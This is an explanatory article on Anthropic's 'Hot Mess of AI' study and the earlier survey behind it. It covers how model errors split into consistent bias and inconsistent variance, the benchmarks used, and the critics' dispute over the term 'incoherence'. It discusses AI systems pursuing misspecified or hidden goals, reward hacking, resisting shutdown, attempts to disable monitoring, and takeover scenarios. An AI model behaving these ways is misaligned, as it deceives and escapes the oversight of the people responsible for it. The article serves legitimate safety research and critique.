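# Anthropic's "Hot Mess" Study: Do AI Failures Become More Consistent or Less as Models and Tasks Grow?

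## The question and the study

When an AI system does something its designers did not want, it may be steadily pursuing a wrong goal, so that its errors are consistent, or its behaviour may serve no goal and go wrong differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the error in AI models is of each kind, and whether the mix shifts as models become more capable and tasks become harder.

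The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave a well-known example of the steady form, in which a perfectly competent machine causes harm because of its goal. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined a superintelligence (a machine far better than the best human minds in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

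Hägele and colleagues illustrated the other form in a post on Anthropic's alignment blog that accompanied the paper. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. The AI has a good goal but fails to stick to it, as people often do. The "hot mess" of the title, American slang for someone in obvious disarray, comes from a 2023 blog post in which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, conjectured that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

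Which picture is closer to the truth matters partly because the two failures give different amounts of warning. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that an AI that consistently pursues a slightly wrong goal may seem cooperative until that goal conflicts with human interests, whereas an incoherent one will show its faults at every stage of development. He tied the first kind of failure to existential risk and the second to industrial accidents and misinformation. His point about warning seems right for frequent faults but weaker for rare ones, since an AI plant operator that becomes incoherent once in a hundred thousand shifts could pass a long series of tests. The two failures also call for different precautions. A vote among several copies of an AI will catch many random failures but will only confirm a wrong goal that all the copies share.

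Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make two problems relatively more important for research: reward hacking, where a model scores well on the training or test measure without doing what its developers intended, and goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards an objective that differs from what they wanted. This may seem surprising, because both problems produce consistent errors, the kind the study predicts will matter less. One fear in AI safety is that developers will train towards a sound objective and end up with a capable optimizer of some other objective that nobody trained for. The authors think their evidence makes this less likely, but they still worry about cases where developers choose the objective badly and the model learns it well. Bostrom's famous paperclip machine is arguably such a case, since in his telling it could arise when well-meaning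 programmers make a big mistake in designing its goal system.

### Who did the work, and on which models

Alexander Hägele, of the Swiss technical university EPFL, and Aryo Pradipta Gema, of the University of Edinburgh, worked on the study in the summer of 2025 as members of the first Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had announced the program as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on AI safety research, with mentors from the company but not as employees. The other authors are Henry Sleight of Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and Ethan Perez and Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic. Sohl-Dickstein was helping to test his own conjecture. The authors published their code and data, so outsiders can check the analysis.

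The paper appeared online as a preprint on 30 January 2026, and the blog post followed in February. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, lists *The Hot Mess of AI* among its 2026 posters. The authors have since revised the paper and now use the term "error-incoherence" for what they first called "incoherence", which is the share of a model's error that comes from differences between its attempts.

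They tested four models or model families, all from the first half of 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini (January) and o4-mini (April), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (May), and Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download and run. They also trained some very small models of their own for a toy problem. They describe the commercial systems as frontier models, which was fair in the summer of 2025. As of December 2026, those systems are several generations old, and the results are not direct evidence about the models that have replaced them.

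### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The chosen token is added to the text and influences the next step, so a different draw near the beginning can change the whole answer. Whoever runs the model can often adjust how random the draws are. For Qwen3, the study limited each draw to at most the 20 most likely tokens and used a temperature of 0.6, a setting that further favors the most likely ones.

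The study gives a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and compares the results. Each attempt is called a run, or a sample. Suppose the right answer to a question is A. A model that chooses C on all 30 runs is making a fully consistent error. If its choices are spread over B, C and D, much of the error comes from inconsistency. In one example from the paper, Sonnet 4's answer to a question about being disconnected switches between A and B on almost every run. This example was chosen because it was among the most variable in the data, so it shows what inconsistency looks like but not how common it is.

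The study compares how separate runs end. It does not measure whether the steps within one run serve a single aim, which is what the example of the distracted plant operator brings to mind.

On the multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, answers could vary with the prompt as well as with random sampling. Prompts for such tests usually open with few-shot examples, a handful of other questions with their answers, which show the model what kind of reply is expected. The study used ten randomly drawn sets of examples and ran each question three times with each set, which makes up the 30 runs. Some of the inconsistency measured on these tests may therefore be a reaction to which examples preceded the question. This is still unwelcome for a user, since the examples have no bearing on the correct answer, but it has a different cause from random sampling.

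The commercial models and Qwen3 are all reasoning models. Their developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, to train them to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning length is the number of tokens a model produces before it answers. It varies between runs on the same question and tends to be greater on questions that models more often get wrong. Users can also influence it through a setting called a reasoning budget. OpenAI's models offered low, medium and high budgets, while the authors gave Sonnet 4 budgets of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tokens.

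Model size is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The study used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3 comes in several sizes built to the same design, which makes it suitable for isolating the effect of size. The study could not do this with the commercial models because their makers do not publish their sizes. It treats size as a stand-in for intelligence but acknowledges that it is an imperfect one.

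### The test sets

Errors can be called consistent only relative to a target, so the "Hot Mess" study used four existing collections of tasks for which someone had already settled the right answer.

GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who hold or are pursuing a PhD in the relevant field get 65% right, while skilled people from outside it get 34% after an average of more than half an hour with unrestricted web access. Guessing would give 25%. When the set came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest 198 questions. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on those 198 in Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, so repeating the study on GPQA today would yield few errors to analyse.

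MMLU is broader and easier. It has nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to nutrition, and the authors used 100 from each subject to save computation. Gema and other researchers estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error. The study's calculations assume that the answer key is correct, so if the key is wrong and a model gives the right answer every time, the analysis will count this as a perfectly consistent mistake.

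SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 tasks, each taken from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model receives the report and the project's code, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. Unit tests hidden from the model, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, then show whether the fix works and whether it broke anything else. In the study, the models worked as agents, issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per task. The researchers recorded which unit tests passed on each run, which is a finer measure than a single pass or fail for the whole task.

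OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, and the company stopped reporting scores on the set. For the hot mess study, the faulty tests probably matter more than the memorization, because a test that rejects correct work will tend to fail every run in the same way. Like MMLU's wrong labels, such tests would tend to make the models' errors look more consistent than they were. That would understate the overall level of inconsistency, which works against the study's thesis, but the effect on trends is harder to guess.

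The last collection, Model-Written Evals, comes from work that Perez led in 2023. Language models wrote much of it, but the study used a portion written by people. Its questions concern advanced AI risk, such as whether the model would want to avoid being switched off or would accept a change to its training objectives. Each question comes with answer options, one of which is labeled as aligned, meaning the answer a safe system should give. The study also removed the options and had the models reply in their own words. Those replies have no single correct answer, so the study measured only how much they varied. Both formats rely on self-report. A model that consistently claims it would accept being switched off is consistent in what it writes about itself, but it may not act that way as an agent.

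### The main findings

On every task and with every frontier model in the study, errors became less consistent as the reasoning, or the sequence of actions, grew longer. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that making models larger is unlikely, by itself, to eliminate inconsistent failure. They also forecast that failures of future AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to pursue, but this extends the patterns to systems and tasks well beyond any they measured.

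## How errors are divided into consistent and inconsistent parts

All of these findings concern a single ratio, which Hägele and colleagues built from the bias-variance decomposition, a standard statistical tool. A bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too heavy every morning has a bias of 2 kg and no variance. A scale that reads 2 kg too heavy half the time and 2 kg too light the other half has high variance but no bias, because its average reading is correct. Statisticians usually square errors before averaging them, which gives both scales the same average error of 4. Taking the average of many readings would remove the second scale's error but not the first's.

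Most real scales have some of both faults. If the readings alternate between 1 kg and 3 kg too heavy, the average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The average reading is 2 kg too heavy, which accounts for 2² = 4 of the total. Each reading also differs from that average by 1 kg, which accounts for the remaining 1. The two parts always add up to the whole:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

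error-incoherence = variance / error

For the third scale it is 1/5, or 0.2. A value of 0 means every attempt goes wrong in the same way. A value of 1 means the average answer is exactly right and all of the error comes from scatter around it.

In the study, the ratio for a set of questions is their total variance divided by their total error. Questions with the most error therefore carry the most weight, and questions the model always gets right don't count, which is sensible because they have no error to divide. The result can differ considerably from the average of the questions' individual ratios.

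### Sampling one model instead of retraining it

In classical statistics, the variation comes from training. A statistician imagines training the same kind of model many times, on different samples of data or on the same data in a different order, and asks how much the models' predictions for one input would differ. High bias often means that the model is too simple to capture the pattern, and high variance often means that it is flexible enough to fit noise in its training data.

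In the "Hot Mess" study, all the variation comes from repeated runs of one finished model, so the variance does not show how a second training run would have turned out. If chance events in training gave a model a strange goal, and the model pursued that goal on every run, the study would count the result as bias, even though a retrained model might have ended up with a different goal or none. Measuring variance this way seems right for a study of deployed systems, since a company typically trains a model once and then runs it many times.

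The textbook formula has a third term, irreducible error, for randomness in the correct answers. The study sets this term to zero, so it has to take the answer keys as correct.

### Scoring a choice among several options

The formula works on numbers, but the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, so the study represents each answer as a list of probabilities, one per option. If A is the correct answer to a four-option question, the ideal list is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model's reply of "C" is recorded as (0, 0, 1, 0).

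The authors also tested the three commercial models in a second format, which required a probability for every option, such as 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. This format was meant to let a model express doubt instead of forcing it to guess, and the paper's main results for these models use it. No more than 1.8% of any model's answers broke the required format at any reasoning budget. The authors report that the results were qualitatively the same in both formats.

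One way to score such lists is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It takes the difference between the correct list and the model's list for each option, squares the differences and adds them up. A perfect answer scores 0 and a confident wrong answer scores 2, because the model has put 1 where there should be 0 and 0 where there should be 1. Write y(c) for the correct value of option c, f(c) for the probability a given run assigns to it, and m(c) for the average of f(c) over all runs. Then:

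error = average over runs of Σ (y(c) − f(c))²

bias² = Σ (y(c) − m(c))²

variance = average over runs of Σ (m(c) − f(c))²

The sums run over the options. The parts add up to the total error for the same reason as with the scales. The gap between a run and the correct answer equals the gap between the run and the average plus the gap between the average and the correct answer. Squaring this produces a cross term, which disappears when averaged over the runs because their departures from the average cancel out.

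The paper's main graphs use a different version, built on cross-entropy, the quantity that developers minimise when they train a language model to predict text. Only the probability assigned to the correct option matters:

error = − average over runs of log f(correct)

With natural logarithms, a run's error is 0 if it gives the correct option a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gives a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01. The paper's appendix omits the minus sign from this formula, which would make every error negative. This is evidently a slip, since the bias and variance that follow are positive.

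Under this score, the ordinary average no longer splits the error exactly. The average that does is the geometric mean, which the study calculates by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, converting back, and rescaling so that the options total 1. Write g(c) for the result. The two parts are then Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

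KL bias = − log g(correct)

KL variance = average over runs of Σ g(c) log (g(c)/f(c))

Suppose a question has two options, and two runs give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.455, but the rescaled geometric mean is only 0.23 because a single very low probability lowers it sharply. The KL bias is 1.46 and the KL variance is 0.89. Up to rounding, they sum to the two runs' average error of 2.36. Error-incoherence is 0.38 in the KL version and 0.40 in the Brier version.

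The two versions can differ much more when a model gives an option zero probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such run would make the error infinite. To prevent this, the study adds 10⁻¹² to every probability before rescaling. A run that rules out the correct answer then has a large but finite error of about 27.6.

The study also calculates bias and variance for a 0/1 score, which marks each answer as right or wrong, using a method that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published in 2000. The method compares each run with the model's most frequent answer. It gives no error-incoherence, because variance adds to the error on some questions and reduces it on others. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each. It gets the first right 60% of the time, so its most frequent answer is correct, its bias is 0 and its variance of 0.4 is the whole of its error.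 It gets the second wrong 60% of the time, so its bias is 1. Its variance is again 0.4, but any answer that differs from its most frequent one is correct, so the variance is subtracted from the bias to give the true error of 0.6. Over both questions, the bias totals 1, the variance 0.8 and the error 1, so the variance has no meaningful share of the total error.

The other kinds of task use measures similar to the Brier version, applied to whether each unit test passed on SWE-bench and to the distance from the best point in the toy problem. For the open-ended replies about AI risk, which have neither a bias nor a ratio, the study used an OpenAI model to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then measured how far the 30 embeddings lay from their average. Different wordings of the same point can increase this figure, so it is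 at best a rough guide to whether a model's position changes from one reply to the next.

### A worked example

The arithmetic below is not in the paper but follows from its formulas. It assumes a question with four options, where A is correct, and a model that answers with one letter each time.

If the model always answers C, its average answer is (0, 0, 1, 0). The bias² is 1² + 1² = 2, and the variance and error-incoherence are both 0. If it instead answers A on 60% of runs, B on 20%, and C and D on 10% each, its average answer is (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the bias² is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.22. The model is wrong on 40% of runs and each wrong run scores 2, so the average error is 0.80. The variance is the remaining 0.58, and the error-incoherence is 0.58/0.80 = 0.725.

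For single-letter answers, the Brier variance is the probability that two runs picked at random give different answers. The error is twice the probability that a run is wrong.

| Answers over many runs (A is correct) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence (Brier) | Error-incoherence (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C every time | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often, never A | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
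| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| A 60%, B 20%, C 10%, D 10% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.725 | about 1 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 | about 1 |

Hägele and colleagues say an error-incoherence of 1 means that errors are random. But a model that guesses at random among four options scores only 0.5 on the Brier version, because its average answer gives the correct option a 25% probability, and the shortfall from 100% counts as bias. Among models that answer with single letters, those that are nearly always right score closest to 1.

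The connection with accuracy is clearest when only one wrong answer tempts the model. Say it picks this rival on a fraction q of runs and the correct answer otherwise. The bias² is 2q² and the variance is 2q(1 − q), so:

error-incoherence (Brier) = 1 − q

The Brier version of error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy on the question. In the KL version, each run that avoids an option contributes about −27.6 to that option's average logarithm, so the geometric mean puts almost all of its weight on the most frequent answer, in effect taking a majority vote. If q, the share of runs that choose the rival answer, is below one half, the vote is correct, hardly any bias remains, and error-incoherence is about 1. If q is above one half, error-incoherence is about (1 − q)/q. A model that chooses the rival on 60% of runs gets 0.40 by the Brier version and 0.67 by the KL version. At 90%, the two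 values are nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.11.

On a single question with one tempting wrong answer, the error rate completely determines the ratio, which complicates the blog post's claim that the ratio separates the type of error from the rate of error. The claim holds up better across a set of questions. Two models might both be right 80% of the time, one because it always misses the same fifth of the questions and the other because it misses every question on a fifth of its runs. With one tempting wrong answer per question, the Brier ratio would be 0 for the first model and 0.8 for the second. But once a model is right on the great majority of runs for every question, its ratio has to be close to 1. For a very accurate model, then, a high ratio mainly means that there are few questions it reliably gets wrong.

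Error-incoherence also depends on the answer format. A model that states probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on every run has no variance, so its whole error of 0.22 is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. A model that picks single letters with those same frequencies has an error of 0.80 and an error-incoherence of 0.725. Doubt that a model expresses steadily therefore counts as consistent error. The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the answer format, and comparisons within one format are safer.

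Unusable answers can also affect the Brier and KL versions differently. When the researchers could not extract an answer, they recorded equal probabilities for all the options. This happened only with two other open model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. With four options, such a run has a Brier error of 0.75, more than a third of the penalty for a confident wrong letter, and a KL error of 1.39, only a twentieth of the corresponding penalty. The paper attributes slight differences between the two versions for these models to this rule.

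### What 30 runs can show

Researchers can only estimate a model's true average answer from the runs they collect. The average of 30 runs lies closer to those particular runs than the true average does, so the calculation understates variance and overstates bias, though it doesn't distort the total error. This makes errors look slightly more consistent than they are. For the Brier version, the estimated variance will be about one thirtieth too low if all the runs are independent. On the tests where 30 runs shared ten sets of examples, the shortfall could approach a tenth if the examples caused most of the variation.

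The authors know of no unbiased estimator (a formula that is right on average for any number of runs) for either version as they use it. Textbooks correct the Brier variance by itself by dividing by 29 instead of 30 when the runs are independent, but this correction does not work for the ratio or the KL version.

To check how many runs they needed, the researchers collected 100 answers from o3-mini to every GPQA question, at the medium reasoning budget. They then repeatedly drew random samples of different sizes to see how much the estimates of bias and variance changed. The averages over the whole question set settled at about 30 runs. The researchers warn that this may not hold for single questions, where further runs keep turning up rare answers.

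Thirty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model errs on a single question. A model that errs on 1% of runs has a 74% chance of making no mistakes in 30, in which case it will appear never to err on that question. Otherwise, it will appear to err at least three times as often as it really does. Even a model that gave the same wrong answer on all 30 runs might still be right nearly one time in ten. These sampling errors largely even out over GPQA's 448 questions, but they even out less fully when the study splits a test into smaller groups of questions.

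### The dispute over "incoherence"

The first version of the paper called the ratio simply "incoherence", and critics soon objected. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a user named RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that the authors had switched between their technical definition and the everyday meaning of the word. He gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence would be very close to 1, but he saw no reason for this to reassure anyone that the model would not coherently pursue goals contrary to their interests. Under the same definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

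In their reply, the authors accepted the point about the broken model but argued that the first model would be much better to have. If it ever pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, they said, that goal would change from run to run.

RobertM's model is more ordinary than it looks, at least if his figure for bias means bias². In the one-rival example, a model that is wrong on one run in 2,000 has a Brier variance of almost exactly 0.001 and a bias² of 0.0000005. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.9995, even though all its failures are identical. If the failures were spread evenly over three wrong answers, the figure would be 0.9997. When failures are rare, the ratio is nearly the same for a model with one fixed way of going wrong as for a model with several, so the paper's inference does not follow from the ratio alone. A high value does show that most runs of the same task would avoid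 the failure, so a vote among several runs would usually correct it. But it does not show whether the rare failures resemble one another, which matters a great deal if one of them is, say, an attempt to disable monitoring.

Some of the objections on the forum drew on games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will soon meet an opponent who always chooses paper, and the only safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and many games have no Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone) without one. A commenter pointed out that a superb player of such games would vary its moves by design and might therefore count as highly incoherent. The same commenter uses language models for creative writing and considers too little variety a serious problem there. The philosophical paper *Why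 Be Random?* gives the example of AlphaZero, which reached the top level among Go programs and randomizes which actions it explores before it moves.

This objection seems to identify a real limit of the measure, but it hardly affects the study's main experiments. Variance counts as error only where someone has fixed a single right answer, as on GPQA or in a unit test, and there a model gains nothing by varying between right and wrong answers. The measure would be a poor choice for individual moves in rock-paper-scissors, though an evaluator could sensibly apply it to whether the player reached its expected score. The objection is stronger for the open-ended questions, where the study recorded variety without any standard for whether it was a fault.

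Another commenter found the premise absurd, since AI companies compete to build agents that can stay on course over ever longer tasks. RobertM likewise cited these companies' efforts to build systems that can reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. The authors replied to him that this confuses how often a model fails with how its failures divide into consistent and inconsistent parts. They said companies work hard to make failures rarer but put no meaningful pressure on that division. In the one-rival case, a model that cuts its error rate from 10% to 1% becomes far more reliable, while its error-incoherence rises from 0.90 to 0.99. This supports the distinction, but it also shows that the two quantities are not independent, and that pressure to reduce failures can change their composition without anyone intending it.

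One commenter made the opposite complaint, that the result for longer tasks is trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance, so variance's share of the error must grow. But a mistake that a model makes on every run is bias. When all of a model's mistakes on a question are the same wrong answer, more frequent mistakes lower the Brier ratio, from 0.9 when the model errs on a tenth of runs to 0.5 when it errs on half. Over a whole test, the ratio could move in either direction, depending on whether the additional mistakes fall on questions that the model always misses or on those it sometimes gets right, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the ratio rises.

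"Bias" also covers consistent errors with different causes. RobertM objected that consistent error from a lack of ability is different from consistent error that reflects what a system is inclined to do. On a chemistry question, a model that always picks C because it has learned a false fact gets the same score as one that knows the right answer but picks C for its own purposes. The authors suggest splitting bias into the average gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible on their tasks, but they did not measure the two separately. Separate measurements might still not distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal, since both could fall into the first gap. A model that hid a different goal during testing might also show no error at all.

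### What the authors changed

One commenter compared the study's choice of word to a habit that the computer scientist Drew McDermott described in his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". The habit is to name something built from mathematics or software after a familiar feature of human minds, then announce discoveries about that feature.

The authors largely conceded this in a comment under RobertM's post. One of them wrote that the name had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author explained that people might also take "coherence" to mean making few errors, or making errors that resemble one another within a single run, and that the study had examined neither. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

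In a later reply, the authors announced changes to the blog post and apologised for its faults. They said they had written the post much more hastily than the paper, although more people would probably read the post. They defended the paper itself and said that RobertM had misjudged it. They also said the revised post makes clear that the measure is also separate from how consistent a model's successful runs are.

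RobertM quoted much of the original post, so readers can compare its list of implications with the revised one.

| Subject | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the main conclusion | The results "are evidence" | They are "a piece of evidence" |
| Long tasks | "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks", now with a note that this is the most robust finding |
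| Larger models | "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
| Research priorities | "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |
| Fourth implication | Unpredictable AI can still cause serious harm | The method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can establish about open-ended goals or hidden objectives |

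Most of these changes narrow a claim to what the study measured. The last one replaces a general warning with a limitation that critics had reason to want. But the revision is incomplete. The post's introduction still explains incoherence as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior that doesn't optimize for any consistent objective". Self-undermining behaviour, such as an agent deleting the file it just wrote, would show up within a single run, not in a comparison of how runs end. The post's summary also still contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment", although a consistently wrong answer to a chemistry question is systematic but not misalignment in the usual sense.

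The paper's abstract changed less. The revised version replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the sentence about what making models larger seems unlikely to eliminate. The preceding sentence still describes larger models as "more incoherent than smaller models" in several settings, without mentioning that the comparison covers only the makeup of their errors. The abstract on the ICLR website still uses "incoherence" throughout its definition of the measure.

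## The 2023 survey of intelligence and coherence

The 2026 paper set out to test an idea that Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google, had published on his website in March 2023 along with a small survey. He questioned one step in a familiar argument about AI risk. In this argument, people will eventually build superintelligent machines, these machines will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goals they have, and goals even slightly at odds with human values will therefore lead to disaster. Sohl-Dickstein thought this assumed that a superintelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent in its behaviour than any human or human institution.

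He doubted this because humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, keep changing their goals and sabotaging themselves. He also wrote that when the language models of the time did something unexpected, it was almost never because they were pursuing some other clear goal, and that their behaviour often depended on small details of the prompt or on chance. He expected more complex systems to be harder to hold to a single goal. His counter-hypothesis, the "hot mess theory of intelligence", was that coherence tends to fall as intelligence rises.

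A footnote restated the hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, as the 2026 paper later did. The usual story about misaligned AI predicts that a superintelligence's failures to do what people want will come mostly from bias, while the hot mess hypothesis predicts that they will come mostly from variance. This version differs from the main hypothesis because a model could become more reliable while variance makes up a larger share of its remaining errors. That result would fit the footnote but not the claim that smarter agents behave less coherently.

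Some readers rejected the premise that people who worry about misaligned AI expect it to be supercoherent. In the LessWrong discussion of the post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter was planning for AIs about as messy as humans, at least at first. Another thought human levels of coherence would be enough for an AI takeover.

### How the survey worked

Neither intelligence nor coherence has an accepted objective measure, so Sohl-Dickstein asked people for their judgments. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them each listed one type of entity: well-known machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people or human institutions. Five scientists then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The person who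 listed the organisms also ranked entities by intelligence, so the 14 people filled 15 roles. Hägele and colleagues report 15 subjects.

Sohl-Dickstein took several precautions against biasing the result. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis, he shuffled the starting order for each of them, and he asked each about only one of the two attributes so that nobody would consider how the two might be related. He also used the lists he received instead of picking entities himself. The list of people included some fictional characters, and he decided before anyone ranked them to analyse them separately. The rankings of these characters were too noisy to interpret, and he left them out of the post.

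He told raters to judge an entity's intelligence by its capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively the entity used it. He phrased the coherence question in three ways to try to make it less ambiguous. Raters had to consider how well they could explain an entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function" (a rule that scores every outcome), how well the behaviour fitted "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

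### What the rankings showed

Sohl-Dickstein averaged the ranks that each entity received. Among living creatures, human organizations and machine learning models alike, the entities that some raters considered more intelligent tended to be considered less coherent by others. The post also reached readers outside AI research through the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which recommended it as "speculative but interesting" in *Are smarter entities more coherent?* (2023).

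The three categories differed in overall coherence. At the same estimated intelligence, machine learning models were rated far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this, since greater intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. But he trusted comparisons across categories less than those within them. At least one rater, seeing no other way to compare the two, had ranked every organization as more intelligent than every individual human because organizations consist of humans.

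Raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings often differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein noted that the trend was larger than the error bars on the averages, so it seemed to hold despite the disagreement. He also thought the disagreement should make people suspicious of what the coherence question had measured. This second point seems more important, because if the six raters understood the question in different ways, it is hard to say what their average describes. Error bars only give some idea of how much the average would change with a different set of similar raters.

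He published the rankings, and a commenter noticed that only two of the five intelligence raters had put GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, above an oak tree. The commenter also thought that the trend did not hold up well among humans alone. Sohl-Dickstein's graph of living creatures combined humans with other organisms, so much of its slope may reflect the contrast between people and much simpler creatures. However, the person who listed the humans was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid, so the list ran only from roughly average intelligence upwards. That narrow range would make any trend among humans harder to see. Either way, the survey provides little evidence about how coherence changes among the most intelligent individuals, the part of the range most relevant to the question about superintelligence.

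### What the raters may have been judging

Sohl-Dickstein himself offered an alternative explanation. People may find it harder to work out the aims of more intelligent beings, and sensible actions they don't understand will look incoherent. Crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, he wrote, but people understand less of what crows do.

Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly said that the raters had probably rewarded simplicity. One imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will not pull the lever when it is thirsty, so it is hardly effective at pursuing goals, but it seems coherent because a simple description covers nearly everything it does. Another objected to Sohl-Dickstein's example of a thermostat as a machine with very little intelligence and extreme coherence. A thermostat appears to pursue a goal only in the conditions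 its designers planned for. If it is hung above a radiator, it will switch off the heating while the rest of the room is still cold.

The question is even stranger for some of the AI models, such as ResNet-18, a small image classifier. One commenter doubted that anyone in the survey could say what it wants.

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that the coherence question confuses having a single well-defined goal with not working against oneself. A person may skilfully pursue a dozen unrelated ambitions, while someone with one simple goal can work against themselves by repeatedly resolving to pursue it and then giving up. If the raters mainly had simplicity of goals in mind, the result is not very surprising, because intelligence lets an agent pursue more goals and more complicated ones.

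But another commenter in that discussion thought the raters had noticed something real. They suggested that Google is more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, in the sense that its parts work together less well. This seems plausible for organizations, and poor coordination is closer to what people usually mean by a hot mess than complicated goals are.

How the lists were made could also have produced part of the trend. Someone who lists institutions will tend to think of prominent ones, and an institution can become prominent by being intelligent or coherent. Suppose that half of all institutions are intelligent and half are coherent, that the two traits are unrelated, and that only institutions with neither trait remain obscure. Every prominent institution that lacks intelligence must then be coherent, whereas only half of the intelligent ones are. Coherence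 would therefore fall with intelligence among the listed institutions, but not among institutions in general. The commenter who raised this problem did not think it applied to the animals and plants. It might apply to the AI models, however, since Sohl-Dickstein had asked for well-known ones.

Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot and its results as suggestive rather than definitive, because it collected the subjective opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. Anthropic's 2026 blog post is also somewhat cautious, saying only that smarter entities "are subjectively judged to behave less coherently". It calls the people surveyed experts, which is a fair description of their knowledge of brains and machine learning but probably not of corporations or governments.

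In their paper, Hägele and colleagues count the same rankings as evidence on scale, a choice that critics dispute. They reverse the order of the coherence ranks and call the result "error-incoherence". The label is misleading, since nobody asked the raters how an entity's errors divide into bias and variance. An organization that makes the same self-defeating mistake every year might rank as a hot mess in the survey, but its mistake would count as bias under the paper's formula.

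### Whether less coherent agents are less dangerous

Even if intelligence does reduce coherence, a more intelligent agent may still be better at getting what it wants. Sohl-Dickstein raised this possibility himself and described the relationship roughly as follows:

effective capability = total capability × fraction of it applied coherently

If one agent has ten times the total capability of another but applies only half as large a fraction of it coherently, it will still be five times as effective. Effectiveness will keep rising as long as each doubling of total capability cuts the coherent fraction by less than half. The survey cannot show whether this holds, because a ranking gives the order of the entities but not the size of the gaps between them. Sohl-Dickstein thought researchers could and should measure effective capability experimentally.

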